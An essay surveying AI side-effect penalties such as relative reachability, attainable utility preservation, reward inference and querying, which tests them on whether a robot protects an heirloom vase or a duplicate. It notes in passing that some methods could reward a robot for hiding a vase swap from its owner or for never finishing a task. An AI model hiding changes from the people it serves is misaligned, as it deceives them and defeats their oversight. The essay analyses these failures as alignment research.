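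The other idea is the loss of something distinctive. Sunstein writes that when a species of tiger dies out, people regret losing the chance to see or use tigers, but they also think that something with no real substitute has gone. He gives the example of a wild river that people value for its origins and history, and for which an artificial watercourse would be a poor replacement. According to *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), a loss can be irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier situation, or because whatever people can do is not enough.

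Relative reachability and AUP measure lost options. AUP closely fits Fisher's conditions because the designers don't yet know the right reward function, they expect to learn more, and some actions would prevent the robot from serving that function once they know it. The penalty in effect adds extra value to staying flexible. Relative reachability does the same for keeping states reachable, without considering how likely anyone is to want each one.

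Adding one action to the three-state example shows that neither penalty measures distinctiveness. The robot can now also "coat" an intact vase, which makes it permanently unbreakable. This gives five states: the original, the coated original, the broken vase, the duplicate, and the coated duplicate. From the untouched room, the robot can reach all five. After breaking the original, it can reach three. After coating the original, it can reach only one, because nothing can break the vase any more. For relative reachability, the table gives the penalties without discounting. For AUP, it gives the expected loss in attainable value for a random reward function as γ approaches 1.

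| Action | States the robot can still reach | Relative reachability penalty | Expected loss under AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the original | 3 of 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 5/6 − 3/4 ≈ 0.083 |
| Coat the original | 1 of 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/6 − 1/2 ≈ 0.333 |

Both measures penalize permanently protecting the heirloom more heavily than destroying it. They are correct as measures of flexibility, because a coated vase leaves fewer things for anyone to do. The encoding gives the original its own states, so the robot has the information that the original is gone, but the loss counts only as two closed options among five.

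Sunstein acknowledges that flexibility is sometimes undesirable. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and a constitution limits what later governments can do. The granddaughter might be glad if the vase could no longer be broken. She might also object to a coating that altered the surface her grandmother had touched. We could not infer either preference from the number of reachable states.

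A finite penalty for losing the original vase is compatible with Sunstein's view, provided that the size of the penalty reflects what was special about the vase. He objects to placing all human goods on a single scale, which might seem to rule out any numerical penalty. But he also says that a distinctive good need not be infinitely valuable, and that people cannot avoid trading such goods against others. A robot crossing a room has to make such trades too.

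## Adding information about particular objects to the measures

Relative reachability and AUP both penalize coating the heirloom more than breaking it, because neither calculation includes what the owner values about it. A designer could add that information in at least six ways. None of the experiments below involves a duplicate, so the conclusions about the original vase come from working through each method's definition.

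### Choosing the weights

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and the attainable utility measure in a single form:

d(current; baseline) = the sum, over all sources of value x, of wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current))

In relative reachability, each source of value x is a state, and Vₓ is the reachability of that state. In AUP, x is an auxiliary reward function, and Vₓ is the value attainable under it. In both, f determines whether gains count as well as losses. The weights wₓ are normally equal, but a designer who knows what the owner wants can change them.

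Suppose the designer puts all the weight on one reward function, which gives 1 whenever the original vase is intact, coated or not. Without discounting, the penalty is 1 for breaking the vase and 0 for coating it, so the robot is no longer penalized more for protecting the heirloom than for destroying it. The penalty for breaking it stays at 1 even if the robot puts out a duplicate.

The designer may not know what kind of owner the robot will have. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), formalizes AUP's original motivation, that an agent should stay able to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives until it learns the true one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the owner wants the original vase and a 90 percent chance that any vase will do. With γ = 0.99 and a duplicate one step away, breaking the vase lowers the expected attainable value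 by 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. Putting out the duplicate reduces this loss only to 0.1.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests learning the probabilities of future tasks from human feedback. That feedback would have to cover replacing a vase with a duplicate, because owners who would accept a duplicate and owners who would not both prefer an intact vase to a broken one.

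Choosing the weights can therefore protect the original if the encoding gives it a separate state. It doesn't make the robot repair anything, and a larger weight doesn't help where the undiscounted penalty for replaceable damage is 0.

Good weights are also hard to find. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward according to the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. Scaling the whole penalty up or down doesn't help, because the toxic process still gets the smaller penalty. Separate value functions for different kinds of waste could fix this, but Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify them an open problem.

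### Inferring preferences from the starting state

A room contains some evidence of what its owner wants. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of the room, they have probably been taking care not to break it. The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works as follows:

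1. The designer describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that the owner's reward is a weighted sum of them.
2. For any given weights, the robot works out how a person with those preferences would tend to act. The model assumes that people nearly always choose the best action when it makes a large difference and act almost randomly when it doesn't.
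3. The robot adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of actions that could have produced the room it now sees.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the present room as probable as possible, taking account of a prior belief about the weights. It then combines the resulting reward with its task reward.

In one test, a simulated person called Alice had crossed a room without stepping on a vase. The algorithm inferred a negative reward for broken vases, and the robot went around the vase. Relative reachability produced the same behaviour.

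The two methods differed when a side effect was desirable. Alice had a battery-powered toy train. When the robot arrived, the train was running and one of her two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that she was willing to use batteries to keep the train going, so the robot fetched the other one. Relative reachability penalized using up the battery, and the robot let the train stop when its task reward didn't include the train.

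The vase feature in this test was the number of broken vases, so no choice of weights could express a preference for the original vase. Adding a feature for the original would be of limited help. Suppose an owner who wants this particular vase would still have it after several years with probability 0.99. The probability is 0.95 for an owner who would accept any vase, because she sometimes breaks one and buys another, and 0.5 for an owner who doesn't care about vases.

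Finding the original vase intact is fairly good evidence that the owner cares about vases, since an intact vase is almost twice as likely if she does. It is very weak evidence that she would refuse a duplicate. If the robot already knows that she cares about vases and starts with a 10 percent probability that she wants this one in particular, finding it intact raises that probability only to about 10.4 percent. A glued vase on the mantelpiece would be stronger evidence that she wants that particular vase, because somebody who only wanted a place for flowers would probably have thrown it out.

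The method can also miss preferences that the owner never had occasion to act on. In another test, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to a different goal. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken it. An heirloom in a locked cabinet would pose the same problem, since even a careless owner would be unlikely to break it there.

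One advantage of the learned reward over reachability is that it depends on the room's actual state. The robot keeps losing reward while the vase is broken, so it has a reason to mend the vase. But if the features only count broken vases, the robot could stop the loss just as well by clearing away the pieces and putting out a duplicate.

### Asking which features may change

The robot could ask the owner directly. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the unsure features unchanged until the owner gives permission, so a badly chosen question can waste time but can't cause damage.

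Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot selects its questions:

1. It plans the best route on the assumption that it may change every unknown feature, and lists the features that this route would change.
2. It locks different combinations of the listed features and plans again, adding any further features that the new routes would change. It stops when it has tried every combination and the list has stopped growing.
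3. From the list, it chooses the questions with the smallest maximum regret, which is how much better other questions could have turned out in the worst case.

Suppose the robot can ask its owner about one feature. Moving the vase would save six steps, and walking on a clean carpet would save four. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the owner says no but would have allowed it to walk on the carpet, for a regret of four. If it asks about the carpet, the regret could be six, so it asks about the vase.

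Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on six-by-six grids with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took less time. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with robots that have no safe route at the start and must ask, for example, whether they may move a particular box.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss "revertible" features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end of the episode. A robot allowed to open a door on these terms has to actually close it again, not just be able to. This fixes the first failure.

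Whether it repairs the second depends on the list of features. If the list includes "vase present" but no feature identifying which vase it is, replacing the original with a duplicate changes no feature, so the robot never needs to ask. If "vase present" is revertible, the robot may break the original as long as it puts out a duplicate in time. Adding a feature for the original fixes both problems, but only if the designer thinks to include it.

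Software agents don't reliably ask questions of this kind. In October 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych reported tests in which it was unclear which of a user's contacts a request referred to. None of the versions they had trained learned to ask, though the question is much like asking which of two similar vases she wants to keep. They concluded that agents don't learn this from examples of mistakes, which fits earlier work suggesting that agents need examples of good clarifying questions.

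### Counting what other people can still do

AUP is based on the robot's own abilities. *Be Considerate* instead rewards an agent, when it finishes, for what others will then be able to achieve. Leaving out a discount factor, the extra reward is

α × the sum, over all value functions V, of P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a possible account of how well somebody could do from a given state, and P(V) is its probability. The number α is a "caring coefficient". In one variant, the agent uses the lower of V(final state) and V(starting state), so it gains nothing by making people better off than they were at the start.

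In one experiment, two agents needed the same key to enter a factory. With a coefficient of 0, the first agent left with the key. Returning it would have made the first agent lose 1 point and spared the second a loss of 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 made the first agent return it. In another example, a very high coefficient caused trouble. One agent hated people walking through its garden, so the acting agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

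The table shows the method's results for owners who can't mend or replace the vase themselves. Each number is the value the owner can still attain after the robot finishes.

| Owner | Original intact | Pieces on the floor | Duplicate on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants any vase | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants the original and can tell the difference | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants the original but can't tell, with value based on the facts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
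| Wants the original but can't tell, with value based on her beliefs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This fixes the first failure for an owner who wants any vase. She can't use the robot's skills after it has gone, so the robot loses the full point if it leaves the pieces on the floor. It therefore has a reason to replace the vase before it leaves. The method also works for an owner who wants the original vase, if the designer knows this.

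The hardest case is an owner who can't tell the difference. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend the method to side effects on people's knowledge and beliefs. They note that secretly changing the world can make a true belief false, as when somebody eats the cake you still expect to have after dinner. Their value function depends on what the person has observed as well as the actual state.

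They tested this in a simulated kitchen where a robot used utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. The person couldn't see into closed cupboards and expected to find everything in its usual place. The robot took extra steps to put each item back. A version that assumed the person could see everything put all the items in one cupboard, where somebody who knew they were there could reach them more quickly. A person looking for the utensils then wasted time searching the wrong cupboard.

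Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly penalize false beliefs. The robot loses reward for causing a false belief only if the belief leads to a worse outcome for the person. If the granddaughter's value function rewards having the original, the robot loses reward for the exchange but loses no additional reward for hiding it.

The method can even favour concealment. In another kitchen test, a cupboard contained food that was out of date but didn't look it. The robot closed the cupboard so the person wouldn't find the food, eat it and become ill. This was helpful, but the same calculation could reward a robot for hiding an exchange of vases if finding out would upset the owner.

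*Be Considerate* doesn't explain how to obtain realistic value functions, which may be on different scales for different people. The agent may also have a reason never to finish, because it receives the penalty for harming others only at the end.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) also defines negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act, but uses symbolic planning. Symbolic planners usually give each object a name, which makes it easy to write a goal about one particular vase. The designer still has to decide whether the name applies to the vase after it has broken and somebody has glued it back together.

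### Labelling a few objects

A designer could label a few specific objects and use an ordinary reachability penalty for everything else. In the room with a hundred vases that nobody can repair, suppose the encoding labels the inherited vase and only counts the other ninety-nine. It then has 2 × 100 = 200 states, because the inherited vase is either intact or broken and the number of other intact vases ranges from 0 to 99. Without discounting, breaking the inherited vase makes half the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking one of the others adds 0.01.

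This seems close to what most owners would want. If the robot can buy more of the ordinary vases, the penalty for breaking one falls to 0, while the inherited vase keeps its full protection. The general penalty still applies to objects nobody thought to list. But the list needs updating, since a vase may become precious only after the grandmother dies.

The system needs a tracker that follows the listed vase itself, not just its position or appearance. It also needs a rule for whether a repaired vase counts as the original, and neither obvious rule works well. If the glued vase counts and the robot can glue it, the undiscounted penalty for breaking it falls from 0.5 to 0. If the glued vase doesn't count, the penalty is 0.5 whether the robot glues the pieces or throws them away.

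A separate label for "glued original" avoids this choice. Suppose the owner values the unbroken vase at 1 and the glued one at 0.7, and the designer penalizes losses of attainable value. If the robot can glue the vase, breaking it incurs a penalty of 0.3, and throwing the pieces away adds another 0.7. This gives the robot a reason to be careful with the vase and with the pieces. But the 0.7 has to come from outside the formula, and the penalty still doesn't ensure that the robot ever glues the vase.

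Dividing a listed object causes the same problem as it did with the ship of Theseus. Suppose the list includes a peony from the grandmother's garden, and a gardener splits its roots and plants the halves in separate beds. The designer has to decide whether one surviving plant is enough, both must survive, or neither counts as the original.

The owner can deal with a short list without a general theory of identity. If somebody proposes dividing the peony, she can say what she thinks without settling what she would say about a ship. This is much more practical than writing tests for every object in the house, but the robot has to recognize when to ask her.

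### Learning which objects matter

The last approach is to have the system learn to describe the world in terms of objects. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* that people care about things like trees and windows and hardly at all about how air molecules move. He argues that a reliable account of abstraction would make it possible to measure impact in terms of the things people care about.

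Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. The proposed reason is that very little of the information about any part of the world survives over long distances. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. According to his telephone theorem, in worlds where things interact directly only with their neighbours, the only information that matters far away is information that is almost perfectly conserved as it travels.

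He also sees a direct connection with AUP. Most possible goals concern things far from the agent, which it can influence only through information that travels that far, so averaging over many goals should pick out the same high-level features. If so, AUP might largely ignore the air molecules without a designer choosing the encoding by hand.

When Wentworth described the theory, its mathematics didn't yet cover which agents would use the same abstractions. He thought that finding physical concepts such as "water bottle" might require a lot of data about this particular world.

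Even a complete theory might not protect the original vase. The concept "vase" applies equally to a duplicate. A system might learn to represent one vase as a continuing object with a history, since photographs, wills and family memories preserve information about who owned it. But if someone secretly swapped the vase for a perfect duplicate, nobody could tell from these records which vase was on the table. A method that keeps only the information that reaches distant places would discard the difference the granddaughter cares about.

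### The dispute over value-agnostic measures

Most of these approaches give up on a value-agnostic measure. Turner objected in 2018 that designers want impact measures mainly as protection in case an AI has learned the wrong values. If the measure relies on learned values, it may fail along with the system it is supposed to guard against. He also argued that a measure that could reliably separate good effects from bad ones would already solve alignment, because an agent could just pursue the good effects. He later stopped endorsing the list of criteria in which he made these arguments.

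The strength of Turner's first argument depends on whether the task reward and the impact measure make the same mistakes. Suppose each leaves out the heirloom in 10 percent of homes. If the mistakes are independent, both leave it out in 1 percent of homes. If both use the same learned model, both leave it out in 10 percent. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to take the penalty's weights from the model that supplies the task reward. It is a weaker objection to asking the owner or using her list, although the robot still has to match her words to the right vase.

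His second argument applies to a measure that judges every possible effect, but knowing which five objects in a house are irreplaceable is a much smaller task. This supports Krakovna's reply to Armstrong that an impact measure only has to require less information about preferences than a system that learns human values in general. Besides, a measure can't be fully value-agnostic, because whoever chooses the encoding decides which differences matter.

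A cautious designer could calculate both a general penalty and one based on learned preferences, and apply the larger. An heirloom that the system failed to recognize would then still have the general protection, and mistaking a mug for an heirloom would only be inconvenient. But learned preferences could never lower the general penalty for a side effect that people would welcome. Alice's train would stop again, and Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant would have a reason not to remove carbon dioxide from the air even if it could do so at no cost.

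### Comparison of the six approaches

| Approach | What it needs to know about identity | Does the robot have a reason to repair damage? | Can a duplicate pass for the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights or rewards | Whether the owner wants the original, and how likely that is | Not reliably | Only if no reward refers to the original |
| Inference from the starting state | Which vase is present, and signs of how the owner has treated replacements | Yes, because the reward depends on the actual state | Usually, because most rooms contain few such signs |
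| Questions about features | Which vase is present, as a feature the robot can ask about | Yes, for revertible features | Not if the owner locks that feature |
| Other people's abilities | Whether each person values the original, any vase, or believing that she has the original | Yes, if people can't easily repair the damage themselves | Yes, if the value depends only on beliefs |
| Labels for listed objects | Which objects to list, how to track them, and what counts as the same object after repair or division | Not reliably | Not for listed objects, if the tracker works |
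| Learned abstractions | Whether an object's history is part of the abstraction | Not reliably | Yes, if the exchange leaves no trace |
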